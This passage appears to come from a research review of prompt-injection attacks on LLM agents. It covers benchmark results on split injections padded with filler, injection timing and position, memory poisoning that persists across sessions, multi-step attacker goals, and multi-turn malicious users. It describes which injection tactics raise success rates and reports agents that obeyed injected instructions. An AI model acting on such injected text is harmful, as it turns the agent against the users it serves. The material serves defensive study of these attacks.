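*Divide and Inject* applies a similar idea to agents that work with email, GitHub and Slack. The researchers varied the amount of filler, which made only a modest difference. They also separated the effect of filler from that of splitting the instruction. They used the four models on which the split attack had the largest advantage over a complete instruction.

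| Injected instruction | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Split into pieces | 0% | 75.3% |

Filler made little difference to the success rate of a complete instruction, which fell on three models and rose on one. The average decrease of four points could be chance. Filler had a decisive effect when the instruction was split, though the effect was probably larger on the chosen models than it would be on a typical model.

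The researchers optimized the attack separately in each of the four conditions, with up to 129 trial runs per case. The figures therefore describe the best attack each search found, and they don't measure the effect of adding filler around a fixed text. Splitting the instruction without this optimization succeeded in only 5.1% of cases on average across seven models, so an ordinary attacker who scatters an instruction through a web page would probably fail.

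The amount of filler also mattered much less than its presence. On the same four models, the split attack succeeded in about 70% of cases with 2,000 tokens of filler, which is less than an average web page. It succeeded in 75% with 8,000 tokens and 70% with 16,000. This is good evidence that a long context can make a carefully adapted attack possible, but not that each additional page makes the agent easier to redirect.

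It is unclear why the split version never worked without filler, since adjacent pieces should be the easiest to combine. One guess is that the agents recognized the pieces as manipulation when no other text surrounded them.

The attack also worked when the researchers put the pieces in separate tool results, as if the agent had opened several pages. It succeeded in 41% of cases with 8,000 tokens of filler and 48% with 16,000. Success rates at 16,000 tokens varied widely by model, from 96% for Ministral-3-14B to 4% for Qwen-3.6-27B and zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

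Most successful attacks needed both pieces. When the researchers removed one, at most 29% of the attacks that had worked before still succeeded, depending on the model and the environment. The risk described in *Divide and Inject* could therefore grow faster with reading than the risk from complete injections. Suppose the pieces are on two separate pages and an agent has an independent 10% chance of opening each, so it has a 1% chance of reading both. If a longer session doubles the chance for each page to 20%, the chance of reading both quadruples to 4%.

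## Agent experiments on when an injection is read and when it takes effect

An agent may read an injection on the first page of a session or on the thirtieth, and may act on it immediately or many steps later. An agent that has already read several harmless results has a plan to follow, so a stray instruction might seem out of place. But an injection read early has more steps in which to take effect.

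Researchers who study agents can vary the *injection step*, the step of the run at which the agent first reads the injection, and record how many steps pass before the agent acts on it. Experiments on single documents can't test this timing, because the model answers only once.

### Injections at five steps of a short task

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, by Mohammadreza Rashidi, reports the steepest decline in attack success for later injections. Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks, such as listing the week's meetings or summarizing a financial report. An agent could complete each task by using three tools in order. Rashidi then added an injection to one tool's output, such as an instruction to email data to an outside address. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's address or other target appeared in an action the agent took.

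The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The attack success rate (ASR) was 60% with the injection at the first step, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and zero at the fourth and fifth. These rates count all runs, including those in which the agent finished before it reached the injection. In one task, the agent opened the calendar, answered the user's question about meetings and stopped, so it never opened the contact list that contained the injection.

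Rashidi also counted these runs separately, so readers can calculate how often the attack succeeded when the agent did reach the injection.

| Injection step | Succeeded | Resisted | Never reached | ASR, all 20 runs | ASR, runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% (12 of 18) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% (4 of 7) |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% (0 of 4) |
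| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% (0 of 1) |

The overall rate fell by two thirds between the first and second steps, mostly because exposure dropped from 90% of runs to 35%. Susceptibility dropped only from 67% to 57%. If 90% of runs had reached the injection at every step, the overall rates for the first three steps would have been about 60%, 51% and 26%.

The fall from 20% to 10%, by contrast, came entirely from lower susceptibility. Seven runs reached the injection at the second step and seven at the third, so exposure did not change. In one passage, Rashidi attributes the later declines to tasks that ended early, but that does not explain this one.

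It is also a difference of only two runs. The 95% confidence interval is 8% to 64% for 2 successes out of 7, and 44% to 84% for 12 out of 18. The zeros for the last two steps come from five runs combined. If the agent had obeyed as often as it did at the third step, five runs would still have contained no success about 19% of the time. All the later steps together had 6 successes in 19 runs that reached the injection (32%), compared with 67% at the first step. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so susceptibility may really decline, but this is much less certain than the headline figures suggest.

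### Why the later runs are hard to compare

The runs that reached a late injection were not a random sample of the tasks. No task required more than three tools, so an agent could reach the fourth or fifth step only by making extra calls. These agents may have been working on harder questions or more careful in general.

In the four tasks that involved reading files, the agent reached the second step more reliably because it usually had to search for a file and then open it. The attack succeeded twice with the injection at the first step, three times at the second and once at the third. Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, but there was no sign that moving the injection from the first step to the second protected the agent.

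Even the step numbers are approximate. Rashidi judged whether the agent had reached the injection by counting its tool calls, assuming it used the tools in order. In one of the two successful injections at the third step, the agent had skipped ahead and called the injected tool first or second (the paper gives both). A programming error also prevented delivery of the injection in five combinations of task and step. The error affected tools that perform actions, such as sending email, and nearly all of those came third in their tasks. If any of these runs counted as resistance, susceptibility at the third step is understated.

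Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results give the agent a clear sense of its task, which makes an injection seem irrelevant. This is plausible, but Rashidi acknowledges that the choice of tasks could also explain the pattern. A better test would add harmless steps before the injection in the same task and require the agent to complete them all.

Rashidi also proposes screening only the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. That advice depends on the tasks being short. In the hotel session, 29 of the 30 pages come after the first, and an attacker who knew about the screening would put the injection in one of those.

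Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% at every step. With the injection at the first step, it resisted in 11 of the 20 runs and never read the injection in the other 9, because it called no tools. This is good evidence that it was harder to redirect than GPT-4o-mini with these injections. But Haiku's results can't show whether the injection step matters, because it never obeyed an injection at any step. It also seldom got far enough to test this, since only 18 of its 120 runs included more than one tool call.

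### Conflicting figures for the turn limit

Rashidi also tested whether limiting the agent to three, five or seven turns changed the ASR. The abstract describes the ASR as stable across the three limits, but an overview figure gives 10%, 65% and 65% and notes that a limit of three blocks the attack.

The detailed results support the abstract. With the injection at the first step, the attack success rates were 60%, 60% and 65% across the three turn limits. Under every limit, the rate was 20% at the second step and 10% at the third. The counts are also consistent with these rates. With a limit of three turns, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, the agent resisted in 7, and 1 run never reached the injection. The overview figure is therefore probably wrong or out of date.

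A stable rate is unsurprising when every task needs at most three tools. A turn limit could still matter for an agent that needs to open thirty pages, since a limit of ten would prevent it from reading the other twenty.

### Shopping agents that start closer to the injection

StakeBench, Wang and colleagues' test of shopping agents, uses longer tasks. The agent works in a realistic online shop and can take up to 100 steps to search, read reviews, fill a cart and pay. Attackers can write reviews and set ratings, as an ordinary customer could, but they can't change the agent or the shop's software.

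The researchers adapted 22 attack templates to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran each case three times on each of four combinations of agent software and model, for 3,168 runs. Nine templates put the malicious instruction directly in the user's request, and the other 13 were injections in the strict sense, placed in reviews. The table gives the results for the injections.

| Agent software | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
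|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 42% | 69% |
| BrowserUse | 53% | 54% |

Changing the model made a 27-point difference with NanoBrowser and almost none with BrowserUse, so a model's rate in one agent may not apply in another. These rates count every attacked run, including any in which the agent never reached the review containing the injection.

To see how much the earlier steps mattered, Wang and colleagues tested one kind of attack, in which a review steers the agent toward a product the attacker prefers. They started BrowserUse at the shop's homepage, the search results, the product page, or the injected instruction itself. The ASR was 70.8% from the homepage and 97.2% from the instruction.

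After inspecting the runs, the researchers attributed the gap to agents that failed before they reached the injection. If they are right, and agents that read the injection obeyed 97.2% of the time in both cases, then about 73% of the full runs reached it (0.708 divided by 0.972). Counting the runs that reached it would test this explanation better. If the count were above 73%, the earlier steps would also have made the agent somewhat harder to redirect.

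Wang and colleagues infer that the measured rates are a lower bound on the threat to more capable agents, because those agents will complete the early steps more reliably. This reasoning is sound for exposure, but newer models may also resist more of the injections they read, so the overall rate could rise or fall.

### The same injection in a different reading order

A fairer test of timing would count only runs in which the agent read the injection, and would vary the reading order without changing the task. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close in *Where You Inject Matters*. They built 30 long tasks covering programming, general tool use and office work, and put the same injection in different places. Unless they state otherwise, their success rates include only runs in which the injected text reached the agent.

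In the office setting, the agent gathered information from services such as Slack and GitHub. Guo and colleagues ran 1,440 tests covering all 24 reading orders. The injection's success rate varied little with how late the agent read it, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

This is the best evidence here that a late injection isn't inherently weaker, though it can't rule out a modest effect. GPT-5.4 rarely obeyed injections in the office setting, with average success rates of about 2% to 6% depending on the injection's position in the text. If rates were similarly low in the test of reading order, a drop from 5% to 3% could easily have gone unnoticed.

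*ToolHazard* (2026) reports the opposite result. Injections at the earliest point an agent could reach succeeded more often than those at the second-earliest point or a random one. But more runs probably reach an earlier point, so at least part of that advantage may come from exposure, as it did in Rashidi's experiment.

Position *within* a text had a clearer effect. Guo and colleagues found that injections succeeded most often at the end of a file or message in all three settings. The gap was largest for GPT-4o in the tool-use setting, where the success rate was 51% at the end and 40% in both the middle and at the start. In the programming setting, the differences were at most two points. *ToolHazard* also found that injections worked better in later fields of a tool's response.

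These findings are compatible with the small effect of reading order, because an injection at the end of a newly opened page comes shortly before the agent's next decision, whether that page is the third it has opened or the thirtieth.

### What the agent is reading and doing at the time

The kind of text containing the injection made a larger difference than reading order. In the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 followed an injection in a README or TODO file (where programmers leave explanations and reminders) 2.6 times as often as the same injection in a code or data file. An instruction to collect information about the system succeeded 86% of the time in a README and 19% of the time in a code file.

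This could easily look like an effect of timing. Programmers put setup instructions in a README, so an agent often opens it near the beginning of a task. A researcher who compared early and late injections without noting the type of file might conclude that agents become more careful over time, when they had actually moved from instructions to data. (Agents differ here, too. One using Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs.)

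An injected request is also more likely to succeed when it fits what the agent is already doing. In one StakeBench experiment, BrowserUse bought the attacker's product 71% of the time when it was from the category the user wanted and 31% when it was from a different one. For NanoBrowser, the rates were 79% and 28%. An injected instruction to book a particular hotel room would probably be more dangerous when the agent is comparing rooms than when it is checking train times, regardless of how many pages it has read.

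An agent that doesn't obey an injection may not have recognized it as an attack. Of the failed injections that Guo and colleagues examined in the tool-use setting, GPT-4o ignored 81%, explicitly refused fewer than 1%, and tried but failed to carry out the remaining 18%. GPT-5.4 ignored 67% and refused 33%. An ignored injection remains in the context, so the agent might still act on it later, when the request fits its next step better. None of these tests measured how often that happens.

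### Steps elapsed and shortest recorded path

The time between reading an injection and acting on it can also be misleading. Hossain and Haldar (2026) argue in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* that the two events can be many steps apart but still have a short connection through something the agent has saved.

Suppose an agent reads a document containing an injection at step 5 and saves the instruction in a note at step 6. It does other work until step 24, when it opens the note, and it sends an email at step 25. The injection and the email are 20 steps apart. But the agent's log also links saving the note to opening it, so the path from the document to the saved note, the opened note and then the email has only three links.

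Hossain and Haldar call the first number the sequence distance, $D_T$, and the second the influence distance, $D_I$. The gap between them is

$$G = D_T - D_I$$

which is $20 - 3 = 17$ in this example. The influence distance can never be longer, because every ordinary step is also a permitted link. The extra links come from exact records, such as a note's identifier or a batch of tool calls that the model issued together. No model has to judge whether two pieces of text are related.

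The researchers applied this to 360 runs of AgentDojo tasks designed to be long, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pairing each injection with the sensitive actions in its run (sending an email or creating a report) gave 454 pairs. The median sequence distance was 23 and the median influence distance was 12. The two distances differed in 97% of the pairs.

That percentage partly reflects the design of the tasks. The agent had tools for saving and opening notes, and half of the attacks were built around them. In shorter banking tasks with no notes, and with a stricter definition of links, only 34% of pairs had a shortcut. The stricter definition raises the median influence distance in the long tasks from 12 to 16.5, so the size of the gap depends considerably on how links are defined.

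A short path also doesn't prove that the agent used it. While the original document is still in the context, the agent can act on it without opening the note. The note matters most after the software has removed the document from the context or the session has ended.

### Whether a longer delay makes an attack less likely to succeed

Hossain and Haldar then tested whether either distance predicted success. They used only the 274 pairs from the two OpenAI models because the Claude models almost never followed the injected instructions. The attack success rate was 1.1% for Haiku 4.5 and zero for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 50% for GPT-4o-mini and 69% for GPT-4o.

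They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of success while the others stay the same.

| Factor | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| One more elapsed step | −0.110 | About 10% lower |
| One more link of gap | 0.066 | About 7% higher, but could be chance ($p = 0.088$) |
| Delayed attack instead of a direct one | 1.168 | About 3.2 times as high |

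The researchers found no statistically significant link between the gap and attack success after accounting for elapsed steps, the type of attack and the model. The estimate suggests that shortcuts may help the attacker, so a larger study might find an effect. For now, researchers can use the gap to find where untrusted text might have influenced an action, but not to estimate how likely an attack is to work.

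Elapsed steps were more clearly associated with injection success. Ten more steps were associated with a drop in the odds of success to about a third, so a 60% chance would fall to about 33%. This association alone doesn't show that injections lose their effect as the agent works.

However, the researchers did not set the number of elapsed steps, and an attack's success can affect it. If a direct attack works, the agent may send the attacker's email immediately after reading the injection, but if it fails, the only sensitive action left in the run may be the report the user requested, which normally comes near the end. Successful attacks would then have fewer elapsed steps even if the passage of time had no effect on the agent. Harmless actions of this kind make up 73 of the 274 pairs analyzed.

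Delayed attacks, which had the agent save something and retrieve it later, succeeded more often than direct ones at the same number of elapsed steps. This also counts against a simple fading effect. An attacker who expects a delay can apparently plan for it. To isolate the effect of the delay, researchers would have to keep the injection and the action it requests fixed and vary the amount of harmless work between them.

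### Injections that outlast the session

An injection saved in a note can take effect in a later session. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack survives from one session to the next. They gave an agent a malicious request that could change its memory or files, then ended the session and deleted the conversation, keeping only the agent's saved material. A new session then began with an ordinary request from the user.

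The 486 cases cover online shopping, travel and finance, and the researchers ran each one three times on five models. They counted successes at three stages.

| Stage | Average rate |
|---|---|
| The agent saved the malicious content | 77.4% |
| The saved content entered the new session's context | 86.3% of saved cases |
| The agent acted on it | 64.6% of the cases that entered the context |
| All three | 41.9% |

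(Multiplying the three averages gives 43%, slightly more than the overall rate, because the rates vary between models.)

Models with similar overall rates can have different weaknesses. In the shopping tasks, the overall rates were 35% for GLM-5.1 and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. GLM-5.1 saved the malicious content only 37% of the time but acted on it every time it reappeared. Llama-3.1-8B saved it 96% of the time and acted on it in 40% of the cases where it reappeared. GLM-5.1 would therefore improve most by checking its own notes for malicious instructions before acting on them, and Llama-3.1-8B by choosing more carefully what to save.

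The attacker's goal made an even larger difference. Planting false facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases, changing the agent's actions in 35.5%, and changing its preferences in 6.8%. A false note that a hotel has closed might be more effective than a note telling the agent to favor a competitor, because the agent has little reason to doubt a fact in its own memory but can check a supposed preference against the user's latest request.

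How the software loads saved material also affects whether malicious content reaches the model. When the software loaded a file at the start of every session, the malicious content always reached the model. When the agent had to search its memory first, the content reached the model only about half the time, mostly because the agent didn't search. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found a similar difference between two agents. Poisoned memories affected later sessions in both, but more often in Hermes, which loads its memory automatically, than in OpenClaw.

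Each case behind the 41.9% began with a malicious request that the agent had to process, so the figure doesn't measure the risk from reading one bad web page. A sentence in a hotel review would first have to get the agent to save it while the agent was doing something else.

### How long a saved instruction lasts

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks delivered through outside material, such as a shared note. The researchers tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once the agent had saved an injected rule, it followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the combination. In 56% of those sessions on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no unusual behavior, so the user would have had little reason to check the result.

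These rates apply only to rules the agent had already saved, and the main experiment made saving them easy. The task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the researchers repeated the request once if the first attempt failed.

A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to the hotel example. Claude Code, using Claude Haiku 5.5, compared sellers on a test web page with an injected instruction to remember one seller and rank it first in future. The agent saw the page once. In a new session without the page, it followed the injected preference in 42.5% of cases when the injection was text and 40% when it was part of an image. With a clean image, it made the same choice in 2.5% of cases. Xie and colleagues had found preferences much harder to change, so the wording of the injection and the type of choice probably matter a lot.

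*MemHarmBench* also directly tests whether an injection's effect fades. Claude Code read an injection once, then completed zero, two or four unrelated sessions before a task to which the saved rule applied.

| Model | No sessions in between | Four sessions in between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 50% |

The table covers only cases in which the agent initially saved the rule. Across all cases, the rate fell by five points for each model. With each model, nine attacks that worked immediately failed after four sessions, and three that failed immediately worked after four sessions. A nine-to-three split could be chance, but a small decline is fairly likely because both models showed the same split.

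*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, and found that attack success did not generally decline steadily after rounds of harmless interaction, although it fell in some scenarios. Four sessions may be less than a day's work for a regular user. If a saved rule still works half the time after that, a single injection can affect many later tasks, even those where the agent reads nothing from the web.

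## Agent experiments on task length and complexity

Researchers call an agent's task complex for at least four reasons, and each can affect injections differently. The hotel example can vary in all four ways.

| What grows | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the user's task | Book a named hotel | Search, compare thirty hotels and book one |
| Steps in the attacker's goal | Open a link | Create a password for the user's account, copy it and send it to a stranger |
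| Sources to combine | Take a price from one page | Weigh prices and reviews from ten sites |
| Ambiguity of the request | "The cheapest double room at this hotel" | "Somewhere nice" |

When the user's task has more steps, the agent reads more and makes more decisions at which it could act on an injection. Extra sources also raise its exposure, and if the user's request is unclear, the agent could take the missing details from a stranger's text. An attacker's goal that requires more steps, however, gives the agent more chances to make a mistake before it does any harm.

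### Longer routes through a website

The most direct test of task length comes from *WebTrap*, by Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind LongPIBench. They built a travel website where the agent had to click through 6, 8 or 10 levels of pages to find the answer to the user's question. They put each standard injection on the page that user tasks visit most often, which is the home page in their published example, so exposure was probably close to 100% at every length. The attacker wanted the agent to misuse an account on GitLab, a code-sharing site, or on the forum Reddit.

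The table shows how often the agent, which used the open model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, fully achieved the attacker's goal. The percentages imply 24 runs at each length for GitLab and 18 for Reddit.

| Steps in the user's task | GitLab, injection that names the user's task | GitLab, injection that combines standard tricks | Reddit, injection that names the user's task | Reddit, injection that combines standard tricks |
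|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% (7 runs) | 4% (1) | 11% (2) | 0% |
| 8 | 25% (6) | 8% (2) | 6% (1) | 0% |
| 10 | 58% (14) | 38% (9) | 17% (3) | 11% (2) |

With so few runs, some of these differences could be due to chance. If length made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7 and 14 successes would appear about one time in twelve, and one as large as the gap between 1 and 9 about one time in a hundred. The Reddit figures show a difference in the same direction, but each cell has only zero to three successes.

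Liu and colleagues tested six standard injections. On the GitLab goals, these succeeded in 14 of 144 runs with six-step tasks, 13 with eight-step tasks and 35 with ten-step tasks. Successes rose only between eight and ten steps. If each extra step made the agent a little easier to redirect, they would probably have risen between six and eight steps too. Something particular to the ten-step website may have contributed. The attacker's goal lay behind a single link, seven clicks from the home page in the published example, and a user task deeper in the site might lead the agent closer to that link.

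Agents also began pursuing the attacker's goal more often in longer tasks. With the injection that names the user's task, the agent took at least one step toward a GitLab goal in 12 of 24 runs at six steps, 9 at eight and 22 at ten. About 60% of the runs that began the goal completed it, regardless of task length. Part of the increase could come from how runs were scored, because a model judged whether any step pursued the attacker's goal and longer runs have more steps to flag.

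The damage to the user's own task was clearer. Without an injection, the agent answered the user's question in 96% of the ten-step GitLab runs. With an injection, it did so in only 42% to 63%, depending on which of the six was used, even when the attack success rate (ASR) was zero. In the six-step runs, it answered every time despite the injections.

Length alone didn't make the injections work. In a second environment, the agent searched through ten levels of folders for a file, and none of the four standard injections tested there achieved the attacker's goal in 20 runs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the goal of leaking a file, which required a tool that the user's task didn't use.

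The paper's own attack, which spreads its instructions over several pages instead of one, succeeded in 55% of six-step runs and 71% of ten-step runs across both sites.

### Agents that doubt their route and continue anyway

Liu and colleagues also investigated why longer tasks might help an attacker. They gave the model invented histories of an agent moving through folders, some following the correct path and others including a wrong turn. They then measured how likely the model was to continue along the path and, separately, whether it judged the path correct.

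With a longer history, the model was more likely to continue on both correct and wrong paths. It also labeled more paths as wrong, which is odd because one would expect that to make it turn back more often.

The model seems to have become more likely to call any path wrong, not simply worse at judging paths. Liu and colleagues summarize the result as a loss of reliability in judging the path, which is true for correct paths, since the model increasingly called them wrong. But a model that calls more paths wrong will also catch more of the paths that really are wrong.

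If agents behave this way during attacks, noting a warning sign in their reasoning might not stop them. An agent could note that the hotel site looks strange and still click the next link. The evidence is indirect, because the histories contained no injections and the researchers didn't test whether the models most inclined to continue were also the easiest to redirect.

### Attacks that agents begin but don't finish

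An attacker's goal can require many steps, such as opening an account's settings, creating an access key and sending it to an outside address. For a single injection, the ASR is then a product of three probabilities:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr(\text{reads}) \times \Pr(\text{begins} \mid \text{reads}) \times \Pr(\text{finishes} \mid \text{begins})$$

The first factor is exposure, and the other two together make up susceptibility.

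In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured the last two separately. They ran working copies of GitLab and Reddit and let the attacker do only what an ordinary user could, such as posting an issue or a comment. They combined each of 21 attacker goals with two simple user tasks on the same site and two injection formats, for a total of 84 cases. The agent started on the page with the injection. They used a model to judge whether the agent had begun to follow the injection, and a program to check whether the attacker's goal was complete.

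| Agent's model | Began | Finished | Finished, as a share of those begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% (72 cases) | 17% (14) | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% (45) | 4% (3) | 7% |
| GPT-4o, with labelled screenshots | 43% (36) | 4% (3) | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | 54% (45) | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the agent and setting, agents began the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of cases but finished it in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The agents were poor at long tasks in general, and their success rates on ordinary GitLab and Reddit tasks without injections ranged from 2% to 21%.

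When the researchers labelled the GPT-4o agent's actions by hand, they found that some attacks failed because the agent returned to the user's task after starting on the attacker's. Others failed because it mistakenly clicked on something irrelevant, even though its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes, but it might return to the user's task just as often or more often.

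### Why capability can remove the protection

If an agent completes each step of an attacker's goal with the same independent probability, its chance of completing all of them depends strongly on the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | Two-step goal | Eight-step goal |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 6% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% |

Raising per-step reliability from 70% to 95% less than doubles the chance of finishing a two-step goal, but multiplies the chance of finishing an eight-step goal by more than eleven. Better agents therefore help long attacks most, because at 70% reliability mistakes stop nearly all of them.

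In WASP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began carrying out 54% of the attacks and finished 7% of those. If it finished 66% of those it began, the share of all attacks it finished would rise from 4% to 35%. To keep that share at 4%, its developer would have to reduce the share it begins from 54% to about 5%.

Both factors have changed in newer results. Liu and colleagues reused WASP's attacker goals but gave the agent a simpler interface, so that an agent that failed because of clumsy clicking wouldn't be counted as safe. With the injection that names the user's task, the agent finished 27 of the 43 GitLab attacks it began (63%), compared with at most 19% for the agents in the WASP table. The simpler interface and the newer model probably both contributed, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

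The same researchers found that extra steps still provide some protection. In a pilot study, a single injection contained instructions for the agent to take a harmless detour and then come back. On both short and long websites, the agent followed a detour of several steps less often than a detour of one step. On the long website, it followed the longer detour in 8 of 20 runs.

Some newer models also start following injected instructions less often. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested six models with injections in realistic web interfaces. The injections diverted agents from their tasks in 25% of cases on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates aren't directly comparable with WASP's because the tasks and injections differ, but they suggest that an agent built on a strong model isn't always easy to divert.

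Current agents complete tasks that last hours or days, so developers can no longer rely on an agent failing partway through an attack. Better agents are safer only if the share of attacks they begin falls faster than the share of those attacks they finish rises.

### Injections spread over several tool results

An attacker who can write on several pages can split an attack across them. In *AgentLAB* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. One of their attacks places text in successive tool results. The early text leads the agent to take a step that seems useful for the user's task, such as searching a mailbox, and the later text uses what the agent found to justify the harmful action.

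They compared this with a single message from AgentDojo that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Agent's model | Single message | Text spread over several results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 82% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 43% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-5.1, the percentages are consistent with 144 cases, so successful attacks rose from 3 to 31. A developer who tested only the single message would have concluded that the agent was nearly immune.

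The single message and the spread-out text also differed in how they were written. The single message was a fixed text from 2024, while a model wrote the spread-out text for each case. That model had access to the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and had up to five rounds to revise its text. A fairer comparison would have a model write and revise the single message under the same conditions.

Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the maximum number of attack turns and the number of revision rounds separately. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose to about 80% as the maximum number of attack turns increased from zero to five. On Qwen-3, it levelled off at about 90% after three. More rounds of revision also raised the success rate, but more gradually. This is reasonable evidence that extra pieces of injected text mattered in their own right.

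This test is much weaker evidence that longer user tasks are more dangerous, because every additional turn brought more text from the attacker, whereas an additional hotel page is usually harmless. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes ASEval, a test with a more realistic mixture, in which injections interrupt otherwise harmless runs. An average run has 6.7 user messages and tool results, of which 1.8 contain an injection, still a far higher share than an agent would meet on the open web.

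### When the user is the attacker

In many studies of long attacks, a malicious *user* tries to persuade the agent over several messages to do something harmful. As in the earlier tests of refusals, the agent has to recognize a harmful request rather than an instruction from someone other than the user.

AgentLAB's 644 cases cover malicious users as well as injections. The averages in the last column are over the six models in the previous table.

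| Attack | Source of the attack | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual persuasion | User | 60% | 27% | 56% |
| A chain of requests that each seem harmless | User | 95% | 73% | 91% |
| Gradual change of the agent's goal | Untrusted content | 74% | 5% | 56% |
| Instructions spread over tool results | Untrusted content | 22% | 0% | 54% |
| False memories | Untrusted content | 51% | 39% | 51% |

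The most effective attack by far came from the user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 73% of the harmful request chains but obeyed none of the instructions spread over tool results. Its overall rate of 29% hides this difference. (The overall rate printed for GPT-5.1, 70%, is also wrong. The five results average 60%.)

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied only malicious users in *Unsafer in Many Turns*. They took 365 harmful tasks involving files, databases, websites and other tools, and had a model split each into an average of about three messages. Splitting the tasks raised the ASR by an average of 16 percentage points across the models. The increase ranged from 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose ASR rose from about 45% to 72%.

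Claude's refusals fell by 28 points, almost exactly as much as its successes rose. It completed more harmful tasks mainly because it refused fewer, while the share it tried and failed changed little. Of all split-task runs that ended in neither success nor refusal, 74% failed for technical reasons. As in WASP, a better agent might complete some of these.

Li and colleagues then lengthened 70 of the conversations, either by splitting the harmful task into as many as ten messages or by keeping the original messages and putting simple, unrelated tasks between them. Both methods raised Claude's success rate, and splitting the task further had the larger effect.

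The result for unrelated tasks is more interesting for long sessions, because the harmful messages stayed the same while the amount of harmless work grew. The agent may have found it harder to connect messages that were further apart. The same might happen when an injection is split across web pages, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

They do argue that some of their tasks resemble injections. In one, the user tells the agent to download a file and use the text in it as the title of a forum post. The harmful text is in the file, but the user asked the agent to use it, so even an agent that perfectly separated its user's instructions from a stranger's would publish the post.

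*Helpful to a Fault* supports the general finding about malicious users. It reports that agents completed substantially more illicit tasks when a program made the request in steps, adapting each step to the agent's last reply, than when a single message contained the whole request.

### Short and long attacks across sessions

*AgentCanary* includes attacks that span several sessions. A malicious user first gets the agent to save something harmful, such as a false rule in its memory, and later triggers it with an ordinary-looking request. It tested twelve models on 77 such attacks and on 181 tasks with injections in emails, web pages and other untrusted content.

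On average, the long attacks led to an unsafe outcome in 51% of cases, compared with 9% for the injections. The two groups also differ in who the attacker is and what the attacker can do, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

A better comparison is with *AgentCanary*'s 46 direct requests from a malicious user, which led to an unsafe outcome in 35% of cases on average. The difference between one request and several sessions is therefore about 16 points, which happens to match the average increase that Li and colleagues found. The comparison is still imperfect, because only 46 of the long attacks came from the direct requests, and experts wrote the other 31 separately.

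The effect also depends on the model. MiniMax-M2.5's unsafe rate rose from 37% for direct requests to 62% for the long attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell slightly, from 28% to 25%.

A small change in an injection's wording could matter as much as this difference in length. MiniMax-M2.5 had an unsafe outcome in 1% of the tasks with injections when they used one standard template and in 26% when they used another, with the same user tasks and attacker goals.

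### Many sources and unclear requests

Researchers have tested the number of sources and the ambiguity of the request much less than the number of steps. The closest test of many sources is an attack in AgentLAB that gradually changes the agent's goal. The user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest suitable product, and the attacker adds text to search results and product pages to steer the agent toward quality or a particular brand. In one example, the agent chose a $13.71 shirt on the unaltered site but bought a $49.99 shirt when the attacker's text was present.

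Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated effect of many small influences. That may be right, but they report no version with a single altered page, so one especially persuasive page could have been enough. A researcher could test this by guaranteeing that the agent reads an injection and varying how many other pages the user's question requires. A second version of the experiment could repeat the attacker's message on several of those pages.

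Requiring more sources could also help the agent. If nine hotel pages give similar prices and a tenth lists a $900 room as the only one available, the agent has a reason to doubt the tenth. But the comparison helps only with false facts. If the tenth page instead tells the agent to send the user's passport number before booking, the other nine provide no direct evidence against that instruction.

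*AgentCanary* has 55 tasks in which the request is unclear or omits something important, and the agent could cause harm by guessing. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files because the user didn't say which ones to keep. The safe response is to inspect the files, narrow the action or ask the user. These tasks have no attacker, so they can show that ambiguity is dangerous on its own, but not whether it makes an injection more effective.

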